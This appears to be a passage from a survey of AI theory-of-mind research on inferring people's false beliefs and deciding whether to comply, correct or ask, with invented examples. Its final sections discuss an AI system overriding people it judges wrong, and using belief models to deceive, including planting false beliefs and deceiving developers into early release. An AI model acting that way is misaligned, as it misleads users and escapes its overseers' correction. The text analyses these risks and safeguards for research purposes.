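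Testing a model on new stories rules out memorised answers, but the model could still have learned the pattern the stories follow. Tomer Ullman tested this by altering the pattern. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn and has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 still attributed one to them in many examples of this kind.

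Gandhi and colleagues reply that such a failure is a mistake about what people can see. A model may not realise that people can see through a transparent bag, but still reason correctly about what they believe given what they can see. GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when the story stated that the person could see through the object.

The distinction is fair, but an observer needs both abilities. Before Omar can decide what Ruth believes, he has to judge whether she could have seen the notice about the bridge. Newer evidence suggests that the leading models can make this kind of judgment. SimpleToM's stories involve closed cans, locked phones and hidden defects, and these models rarely misjudged who would know about them. Ullman's examples are therefore very little evidence about the models of 2026, though they are good evidence about GPT-3.5.

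*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, a 2024 paper, reports that the internal activity of language models contains information about what different characters believe. A model could contain this information without using it, so the researchers also altered this activity in two small models and tested them on BigToM's three kinds of question.

Familiarity with common mistakes is often useful for helping someone with a plan. Quilici and colleagues' table of typical mistakes and Calistri's probabilities for misconceptions were attempts to write down what an experienced adviser knows about how people go wrong. A language model that has learned the same thing from millions of help forums will often guess right from that knowledge alone. But it can guess wrong when a case only looks familiar. If the loading bay at Ruth's depot does hand out permits, a model that relies on the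 usual pattern will wrongly tell her that she has forgotten to get one. Altered test items imitate this situation, so they remain useful even for models that pass the standard tests.

### Leaving the planning to a planner

Some researchers use a language model to interpret the text and leave the inference to an explicit planner. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) tried this with written stories about a game show in which a contestant named Alice heads for a gold, silver or bronze trophy. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code that describes the course, the rules or Alice's moves, and the program discards code that doesn't run. A planner finds the most efficient route to each trophy, and the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely Alice is to be heading for each one.

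Over 18 stories, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's judgements. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions directly, their correlations were 0.66 and 0.10. GPT-3.5 was therefore good enough to do the translation for NIPE, even though it inferred goals very poorly by itself.

GPT-4 did well when the rules were ordinary. When the rule was that a key opens only doors of a different colour, the correlation between its answers and people's fell to nearly zero. Like the transparent bag, this rule breaks a familiar pattern, and GPT-4 seems to have ignored it in some stories. It also had trouble with routes. In one story, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice, the bronze is five, and she walks four steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze, since she had walked past the silver, but GPT-4 favoured the silver. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped,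 but the researchers used simple prompts that did not ask for it.

NIPE infers goals from a description of what someone does. A system called CLIPS also uses what the person says. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, designed it for a robot that helps a person in a maze with keys, doors and four gems. Suppose that she takes a few steps and says "Can you pass me the red key?", and there are three red keys. CLIPS works out what she wants as follows:

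1. It lists every possible goal, in this case the four gems, and treats them as equally likely. The list comes from the description of the maze, and the language model has no part in it.
2. For each gem, a planner works out what the person and the robot would do together to reach it. This gives the probability of the steps she has taken, on the assumption that she is softmax-rational.
3. The program picks out the actions in each joint plan that are worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and turns them into possible commands.
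4. A language model estimates how likely someone would be to say "Can you pass me the red key?" if she meant a particular command.
5. The program multiplies the probability of her steps by the probability of her words, and compares the results for the four gems.
6. The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, taking into account all the gems she might still want.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to combine the evidence from her steps and her words. Suppose her steps have a probability of 0.4 if she wants the yellow, blue or green gem, and 0.1 if she wants the red one. Suppose her words have a probability of 0.2 if she wants the yellow or red gem, both of which require a red key, and 0.001 otherwise. Either kind of evidence alone leaves a tie for the most likely gem, but together they make the yellow gem 79 per cent likely and the red one 20 per cent.

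CLIPS counts only the person's actions as evidence of what she wants. The joint plan also includes the robot's actions, so a program that counted those too might infer from the robot standing still that the person wants a gem she can reach without help.

In 30 maze problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants. Versions of CLIPS that used only the person's words or only her actions scored 0.55 and 0.31, respectively. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 0.29, where assigning equal probability to the four gems would have scored 0.25. It received the same instructions as the participants and the last frame of the animation they watched. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it struggled with spatial reasoning and multi-step planning. The comparison shows only what a planner added in 2024, because GPT-4V had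 one attempt at each problem and is now an old model.

In an earlier study, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had people watch a similar team of a person and a robot. In one example, the person began by asking the robot to unlock a blue door, and observers favoured the two gems closest to that door before anyone had moved. Observers who saw the same moves without the request became equally sure only when the robot unlocked the door, about three quarters of the way through.

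### Where CLIPS would misread a mistaken plan

CLIPS cannot represent a false belief, because it assumes that the person plans with the correct map and rules. In one test problem, she asks for a single red key although she needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS treats her request as only part of her plan, so the robot picks up both keys. This helps her whatever she was thinking, but if she believed that one key would open both doors, she will make the same mistake when the robot isn't there.

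Like Bob with an incomplete table, the program has to favour one of the explanations on its list, even if her request makes little sense for any of the gems. A human assistant in that position would begin to wonder whether she had misread the map.

The natural fix would be to list possible beliefs along with the goals, but CLIPS evaluates every item on its list, which would soon become too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when there are too many goals, plans and commands. They suggest that a language model could propose the most likely candidates, which the program would still weigh using Bayes' rule.

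The same group came closer to inferring beliefs in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024). In this version of the maze, some keys are hidden in boxes, and only the player knows what is in them. A hundred people watched the player move and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." The program rates the same statements, using a language model to translate each one into logic. An inverse planner then assigns a probability to every combination of a goal and an arrangement of keys, and the program adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the statement is true. If the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, she probably doesn't think there is a blue key inside.

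The program's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's. A simpler version, which assumed that players always move closer to their goal and never go out of their way for a key, reached 0.19 at best. People departed from Bayes' rule in one respect, by ignoring how probable each statement was before the player moved. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "There is a red key in box 1", so it should start out more probable, but people rated both by the evidence in the player's movements. The program matched people best when it gave every statement a starting probability of 50 per cent.

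The player in this experiment is never wrong about what is in the boxes, so the program can treat her beliefs and the boxes' actual contents as the same thing. Ying and colleagues say their model can't yet explain false beliefs. Omar could use the translation step unchanged, but he would need a planner that represents Ruth's beliefs about the bridge separately from its actual state.

### Systems that search for beliefs

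Several newer systems do explicitly infer beliefs. The one in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers a person's goal and beliefs together from her actions. It represents her beliefs as separate probabilities for each object's location, which keeps the number of possibilities manageable. It could find that someone is looking in the wrong cupboard, but it can't represent a mistaken belief about how the cupboard opens because it only covers beliefs about locations.

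*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that learns to estimate a set of yes-or-no beliefs from what a person has observed and done. A language model supplies a numerical summary of each belief's meaning. The beliefs can be about anything, but their number is fixed, so the system can't add a new one for an unusual plan.

The procedure in *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) generates sets of candidate beliefs as it runs, limiting them to beliefs the person could have formed from the information she had. It scores how well each set explains her behaviour, and continues until its confidence passes a threshold or it reaches a limit on effort. Starting from what she could have known is a sensible way to narrow the search, but like AQUA, the procedure stops once it has an explanation that seems good enough.

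Bercher and colleagues suggest having a language model rate possible changes to a planning model. The roles could also be reversed, with a planner checking the language model's suggestions. For example, the language model might plausibly suggest that Ruth thinks the truck already has a permit, and the planner would show that even with a permit, the plan would fail at the closed bridge. But if she actually thinks the county exempts medical deliveries, either the language model or the planner has to propose that belief before it can be checked.

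### Turning the calendar test round

None of the tests by Gandhi, Gu, Saxena, Yin and their colleagues requires a current model to identify the false belief behind a plan that will fail. BigToM's backward questions come close, but each concerns a single action and comes with possible answers. *CogToM* (2026), a large set of tests based on psychology research, includes stories about misunderstandings in which the model has to recognise that a false belief was the cause. These stories establish that something has gone wrong, whereas an observer who hears a plan has to discover the problem.

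Yin and colleagues' calendars would make a good basis for such a test. In one case, a proposal for five meetings is the best possible for someone who hasn't heard that slot 8 is blocked, but a colleague who knows about the block can see that the proposal won't work. A researcher could give a model the real calendars and this proposal, and ask what the proposer must be wrong about. Unlike the beliefs of the players in Farrell and Ware's police simulation, the proposer's beliefs are on record, because a computer used them to work out the best proposal.

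To resemble a real conversation, the test would also need proposals from people who knew about the block but forgot it, and from people who wanted something other than the cheapest arrangement. Some proposals would be the same whichever of two commitments the person hadn't heard about. In those cases, the model should answer that the plan doesn't show which one the person missed, and it should lose points for confidently picking one.

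## What to do once a false belief is suspected

An observer may be able to decide how to respond to a plan without knowing exactly which belief lies behind it. Bob has calculated a probability of about 79 per cent that Alice did not know about Charlie's allergy, and he must decide what to do before Charlie gets the penicillin. He can give the drug as prescribed, substitute another antibiotic without asking anyone, or ask Alice whether she took the allergy into account.

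### Comply, replace or ask

Suppose that giving penicillin to an allergic patient has a harm of 100, replacing it needlessly a harm of 10, and interrupting Alice with a question a harm of 1. These numbers, like the probabilities, are invented. The harms depend only on whether the allergy is still active. Only one hypothesis on Bob's list says it has lapsed, so he should put the probability that it is still active at 80.5 per cent.

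| What Bob does | Cost if the allergy is active (80.5%) | Cost if it has lapsed (19.5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the penicillin | 100 | 0 | 80.5 |
| Replaces it without asking | 0 | 10 | 1.95 |
| Asks Alice first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bob should ask. More generally, if q is the probability that the allergy is active, the expected loss is 100q from complying and 10(1 − q) from replacing the drug. Complying has the lowest expected loss when q is below 1 per cent, replacing does when q is above 90 per cent, and asking does in between. If Bob cannot ask, he should replace the drug whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

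Asking is the best option over such a wide range of q that Bob's guesses about the priors hardly matter. With the red warning on Charlie's chart, for example, q was only 34 per cent. The expected loss would then be 34 for complying and 6.6 for replacing the drug, but still only 1 for asking. Bob doesn't have to work out whether he or Alice is wrong before he speaks to her.

The costs matter more. If Alice is in surgery and reaching her would cost 5, Bob does better to replace the drug. Asking about the allergy is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.95, the cost of his best option without asking. If the worst outcome were a mild rash with a cost of 1, complying would cost only 0.8, so Bob should give Charlie the drug and say nothing, even though he is fairly sure that Alice has missed something. Favier, Shekhar and Alami make a similar point about robots in *Anticipating False Beliefs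 and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, where they note that redundant communication can be annoying and costly.

The table assumes that a question always settles the matter. Alice could lie if she meant harm, but Bob thinks this so unlikely that it adds less than 0.2 to the expected loss from asking. A bigger problem is that she may be busy and brush off the question, and Bob may then give the drug. If the allergy is active and the chance of this is more than about 1.2 per cent, asking has a higher expected loss than replacing the drug. Bob can reduce this risk by withholding the penicillin until Alice gives him a reason to use it.

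Replacing the drug would also leave Alice unaware of the allergy, so she might prescribe penicillin to Charlie again when Bob is off duty. The table leaves out this risk. Asking Alice a question gives both her and Bob a chance to correct their beliefs.

### Planning what to say or do

*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) describes a program that works out what to say or do by searching for a series of actions after which two agents agree on whether a plan is valid.

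In their main example, a rescue worker stands in a hallway and plans to walk to room A and pick up a medical kit. His robot assistant believes that the kit is in room B and that he thinks it is in room A. The program works backward from the goal to find out what must be true at the start for the plan to succeed:

1. To end up holding the kit, he has to be in room A when he reaches for it, and the kit has to be there too.
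2. Walking from the hallway puts him in room A, so he has to start in the hallway.
3. The plan is therefore valid if he is in the hallway and the kit is in room A, and not otherwise.

Planning researchers call this procedure regression. The robot can now compare its own beliefs about these two conditions with those it attributes to the rescuer, and finds they differ only about the kit. It can tell him that the kit is not in room A, after which they both expect the plan to fail, or it can carry the kit from room B to room A, after which they both expect the plan to work. Similarly, Omar can tell Ruth that the bridge is closed to trucks, or try to persuade the county to open it.

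Agreement alone is a poor aim, because a system that thinks its own plan is sound could reach agreement with a user who doubts it by sabotaging the plan. Shvo and colleagues therefore let the designer specify whose opinion has to prevail. Even then, the two agents may agree only that the plan won't work. The robot's message satisfies the definition by telling the rescuer where the kit isn't, but he still has to look for it. Pollack's sample reply about the mail file was more useful because it also suggested what to do instead.

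In tests on nine kinds of planning problem, the program's solution used communication in 74 per cent of cases. The program searches for the shortest solution, and on average a solution that used messages took two or three actions, compared with five to eight for one that changed the world. Shvo and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects how they set up the problems. The technical appendix to *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* describes a tie between the two. A man wants to tell one colleague a secret without another overhearing, and doesn't know that the door to the next room is open. The program can close the door or tell him that it is open. Since each takes one step, the program picked whichever action came first in its input file.

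The man might well care which the program picked, because telling him about the door lets him decide for himself what to do, while closing it makes his belief true without his ever learning that it was false. Counting steps leaves out this difference, just as counting changes to a model left out how plausible Ruth's possible beliefs were. A program with costs like Bob's could take it into account.

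The program can also handle nested beliefs. For example, a second rescuer may wrongly assume that the first one knows where the kit is, and the robot can tell her that he doesn't. The program gets slower as the nesting gets deeper. When it modeled only what the robot thinks the rescuer thinks, average times ranged from about 1 to 47 seconds, depending on the kind of problem. With five levels of belief, which simple conversations like this one rarely need, average times ranged from 8 minutes to over an hour, and the program ran out of memory on two kinds of problem.

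Shvo and colleagues also tested the messages on 40 people recruited online, who imagined that they belonged to an emergency team with a virtual assistant. They first read that the supply tent was at the east end of the base, although it was at the west end. When asked which of four places they would go to for a medical kit, none chose correctly, but all 40 did after the assistant told them where the tent was. In another scenario, the participants had sent a teammate a message about the tent and had to predict where the teammate would go. At most 5 per cent were right before the assistant told them that the teammate's device was broken, and 95 per cent were right afterwards.

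Participants could hardly have done well before the assistant spoke, because the researchers had given them false or incomplete information. The study is good evidence that the program picks out a useful fact to mention, which Shvo and colleagues describe as a modest objective. But participants had no reason to doubt the assistant, so the study provides no evidence that a doctor confident in her prescription would accept an assistant's correction.

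The method needs the proposer's plan, goal and beliefs as input, so the observer has to infer them first. If the observer is unsure which plan someone has in mind, Shvo and colleagues suggest dealing with all the likely plans together, or with the most probable one at the risk of being wrong. They assume that everyone agrees about what each action requires and does, so the program could represent that Ruth wrongly thinks the bridge is open, but not that she has never heard of the permit.

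Sometimes an observer can prevent the false belief. Favier and colleagues describe a robot and a person cooking pasta together. If the robot salts the water while the person is fetching the pasta from the next room, the person might salt it again, because nobody can see whether water is salted. The robot predicts this when it makes its plan, so it can tell the person about the salt or wait to add it until the person is there to watch. If the robot cleans the counter while the person is away, it doesn't need to mention this, because nothing in the recipe depends on it.

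### Explaining the system's own plan

A person can also doubt a plan that the system proposes. Chakraborti and colleagues call this problem model reconciliation. They call an explanation that ignores the listener's beliefs a soliloquy, and instead look for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the system's plan look best.

Suppose the Fetch robot plans to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, drive, and put the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a waste of time to an operator who doesn't know what the robot has to do before it drives. Telling the operator that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the step, so this one correction doesn't need to be accompanied by any about the torso.

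The smallest correction can be too small, though. If the operator later learns that the torso has to be down as well, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the same plan will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation at the start would have prevented this.

Model reconciliation starts from an estimate of the person's model and changes it until the system's plan makes sense. The result is an explanation to give the person. Omar's search for Ruth's false beliefs goes in the opposite direction, from his own model to a guess at hers. That guess can serve as the estimate that model reconciliation needs.

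A correction that justifies the system's plan may not correct the false belief behind the person's own. Suppose Ruth plans to send a truck over the old bridge because she wrongly believes that trucks can use it, and she has not heard of the newer bridge downstream. Omar suggests the newer bridge and tells her only that it exists and is open to trucks. She agrees because she can see that the new route is shorter. She still thinks that trucks can use the old bridge, and if floods close the new one next week, she will send a truck to the old one. If Omar wants her future plans to work too, he has to correct the belief he inferred from her first plan, even though today's plan no longer depends on it.

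Shvo and colleagues describe an extension of model reconciliation by Sreedharan and colleagues, a planner that can explain itself through its actions as well as in words, or choose a plan that the person will find easier to understand. Shvo and colleagues also note that model reconciliation can handle disagreements about what actions require and what effects they have. A program that uses it could therefore tell Ruth about the permit, which their own program can't yet do.

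### When both partners have gaps

So far the observer has known more than the proposer about the point in dispute. In joint planning, each partner may know something the other needs. Omar knows the bridge is closed, but Ruth may know the jetty is too weak for the boat he would suggest instead.

*Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studied this with recordings of pairs of people playing a version of the building game Minecraft. Each pair had to make a particular material by combining blocks. Each player had part of the recipe, and the two parts together were enough to finish the task, so the players had to talk. The researchers trained a program to predict, from one player's point of view, which steps that player was missing and which of that player's steps the partner was missing. The program used the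 video, the conversation and that player's part of the recipe.

Bara and colleagues scored the program's predictions with F1, which is high only if the program finds most of the missing steps and most of the steps it reports are in fact missing. The program scored 71 to 75 per cent for the partner's gaps but only about 20 per cent for the player's own. The researchers conclude that each partner should tell the other what the other seems to be missing, and ask about their own gaps.

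The advice is sensible, but finding the player's own gaps was harder than finding the partner's. For the partner's gaps, the program only had to decide whether the partner knew each step it already knew. For the player's own gaps, it had to consider every possible connection between materials. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, used the rules of the game to exclude connections that no recipe could contain. This raised the score for the player's own gaps from 28 per cent, when they reran the earlier program, to 58 per cent. On the partner's gaps, their program scored 56 per cent against the earlier one's 65, which they attribute to how they trained it. Omar has no such rules for what might be wrong with a jetty, so he still has to ask.

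The two groups disagree about whether it helps to model the partner's mind. Bara and colleagues gave their program estimates of what the partner was trying to make and what each message was meant to do. Its score for predicting the partner's gaps rose from 71 to 75 per cent, and it changed its predictions less often during a game. Bortoletto and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from such estimates in their own program or the earlier one. They then replaced the estimates with the players' actual answers to questions about the game and each other. The earlier program improved from 61 to 66 per cent on the partner's gaps, but little else changed. They suspect the estimates had mostly captured other patterns in the data.

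This is a fair warning against crediting a program with theory of mind because one of its parts has that name. It is weaker evidence against tracking what a partner believes. The players' answers were rough, since every 75 seconds they could only answer yes, no or maybe to a question such as whether their partner knew how to make blue wool. People find these questions hard too, with an F1 score of only 58 per cent for judging what their partner knew. The players' recipes were also incomplete but contained nothing false, so a program could do well in this game without detecting any false beliefs. Bara and colleagues also assumed that the partners shared a goal and that only one complete recipe would work, so the program never had to determine whether an odd choice showed a false belief or a different preference.

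Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs*, consider teams whose members disagree about which plans are possible. This can happen when partners have learned different conventions, or when only some of them know about a new restriction. Their robot tracks what each member believes about the possible plans and the progress of the work, and what each believes the others believe. Before each action, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and focuses on the most promising ones. The robot can adapt its own actions to the partner's plan, explain why a plan will or won't work, announce what it intends to do, or ask a question.

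Zhang and Williams tested how often the robot's team succeeded and how well the method scaled to larger problems. They report that the robot was better equipped than other agents for teams whose members understand the task differently. The most useful feature for Omar is that the method weighs talking and acting in the same search. If he can easily load the pump onto a small van that is allowed on the bridge, he may not need to discuss trucks with Ruth, but if the pump only fits on a truck, he has to tell her.

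### When the observer is wrong

A robot that corrects its partner will sometimes correct a partner who was right. Bob allowed for the possibility that Charlie's allergy had lapsed, but the program by Shvo and colleagues treats the assistant's own beliefs as settled when it works out the results of its actions. If the assistant wrongly believes that the kit is in room B, it will send the rescuer away from the room where the kit is and then count the disagreement as resolved. The user study could not reveal this problem because the assistant was always right.

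The wording of Bob's correction affects the expected loss. Suppose he tells Alice that Charlie is allergic to penicillin, and she believes him and changes the prescription. The interruption counts as a loss of 1, and the change adds 10 if the allergy has lapsed, so the expected loss is 2.95, which is worse than if Bob had replaced the drug himself. If he instead asks, "Charlie's chart mentions a penicillin allergy. Is that still right?", he gives her the same fact but makes it easier for her to mention last year's test. The expected loss then falls to 1, provided that she says what she knows and he listens.

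Bob also has to judge Alice's answer. If she says that Charlie tested negative last March, he can look up the result. If she says only that she knows what she is doing, he learns very little, because she might say this whether or not she knew about the test. Accepting any confident reply would be over-agreement, and would leave Charlie no safer than if Bob had said nothing.

Some people have a good reason for their plan that they don't want to share. Nadia may have a medical condition that prevents her from flying and may not want to discuss it with a colleague. If Felix keeps asking why she won't take the cheaper flight, the questions would hurt her far more than losing the price of a ticket. He can tell her about the flight once and leave the decision to her. Bob should be more persistent, because a mistake would harm Charlie, who has not agreed to the risk.

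An observer can also tell the person what it has inferred. Saying "I think you're assuming that the bridge is open to trucks" gives Ruth something specific to correct. She may reply that she called the county this morning and got an exemption for medical deliveries, a possibility Omar had not considered. If he had silently planned another route, he would not have found out that his list of explanations was incomplete.

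### Deferring to a person who may be mistaken

Asking doesn't always settle a disagreement. Bob may look for the test result and find nothing, while Alice still insists on penicillin. He then has to decide whether to defer to her. Critch and Krueger describe two rules an AI system might use to make this decision. One is to defer to a person's beliefs when the person is more likely than the system to be right. The other is to defer when the person will believe that the system should have deferred.

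The rule of following whoever is more likely to be right ignores the stakes. Asking was better than following the rule both before and after Bob saw the chart. Before he saw it, he thought that Alice was probably wrong, so the rule would have let him replace the drug without consulting her. After he saw the red warning, he thought there was a 66 per cent chance that the allergy had lapsed. Alice was then more likely to be right, and under the rule he would have given Charlie the penicillin, at an expected loss of 34.

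The other rule depends on what Alice will think later. If Charlie has a severe reaction, she is unlikely to think that Bob should have kept quiet. But she may also believe that an intern should never change a prescription without approval, even when the intern is right about the drug. Critch and Krueger point out that the two rules differ most in cases like this, where a person is wrong but still wants the system to defer. People may want this as a policy, to keep control of the system.

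A policy of not overriding people can be worth the occasional bad decision. A system that overrides people whenever it is confident they are wrong will also do so when it is mistaken, and they will have no way to stop it. Bob can largely avoid the conflict by refusing to take part without taking over. He can decline to give the penicillin himself and call a senior doctor, without putting another drug in Charlie's drip, which leaves the decision with people entitled to make it.

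Both rules require the system to estimate what a person believes. The rule about later approval has another weakness, because the system may be able to influence what the person later believes. If Bob could convince Alice afterwards that he had been right to act alone, he would satisfy the rule no matter what he had done.

### Using a person's beliefs against them

Critch and Krueger warn that a sufficiently detailed model of a person could be used to deceive them. An observer who can work out which belief would lead to a plan can also work out which belief to plant. Suppose the old bridge is open and is the only one for miles, and somebody wants Ruth's truck to take the three-hour detour through the hills. This person can run Omar's search with a different plan and find that Ruth only has to think the bridge is closed, which one forged notice would be enough to make her believe. Critch and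 Krueger also worry about much larger cases, in which a system deceives a whole society, or deceives a few of its own developers into releasing it too early.

In the supply tent study, one false statement led every participant to choose the wrong place. But participants were very easy to mislead because they had no other information and nothing to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would fall for a forged notice.

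Critch and Krueger write that somebody would have to avert these dangers, but they propose no specific method for belief inference. For models of human thinking in general, they suggest that an independent safety-testing institution could keep the most precise ones to itself and use them to test AI systems on simulated people. Without access to those models, companies could not tune their systems to pass. This would offer little protection against the inference in this example, since a language model doesn't need a secret model of Ruth to guess how she would respond to a notice about a bridge.

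As a safeguard, Shvo and colleagues' program lets the assistant tell someone a fact only if the assistant believes it. This rules out the forged notice, but a true statement can also mislead. An assistant trying to get Ruth to take the hill road could tell her that the county closed a bridge to trucks this morning, without saying that it was a different bridge.

In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith look at what people end up believing rather than at each statement. Among plans that reach its goal, their planner favours those that leave people with true beliefs. They suggest that such preferences could also prevent accidental false beliefs, as when a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards and people can't find things. Such a planner would favour telling Ruth which bridge was closed, other things being equal.

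The test puzzles involved simulated agents that move between rooms and make announcements that may be false. In the largest puzzle, the planner needed 7 steps to reach its goal when it had no preferences. With a preference for true beliefs, it found a 32-step plan that produced 60 true beliefs out of a possible 64. With the opposite preference, it found a 27-step plan that left the agents with 52 false beliefs out of 64. Only the list of preferences differed between these runs. The method can therefore make a well-designed system more honest, but it doesn't protect against a designer who wants the system to deceive.

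The planner has two other weaknesses. First, it puts its goal first, so it will lie if it can't reach the goal any other way. A rule against false statements would prevent this, which is a good reason to use both safeguards. Second, it judges truth by its own beliefs, so if it is wrong about the bridge, it will try to give everyone else the same false belief. Klassen and colleagues ran the planner only on puzzles, so nobody yet knows how people would respond to it.

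Openness about the inference would also help. If Omar tells Ruth what he thinks she believes and why he is telling her about the bridge, she can check both against what she knows and notice if the facts he mentions always favour the route he wanted. But she has to take his word for what he has inferred, and a system that set out to deceive her could show her one model of her beliefs while planning with another.
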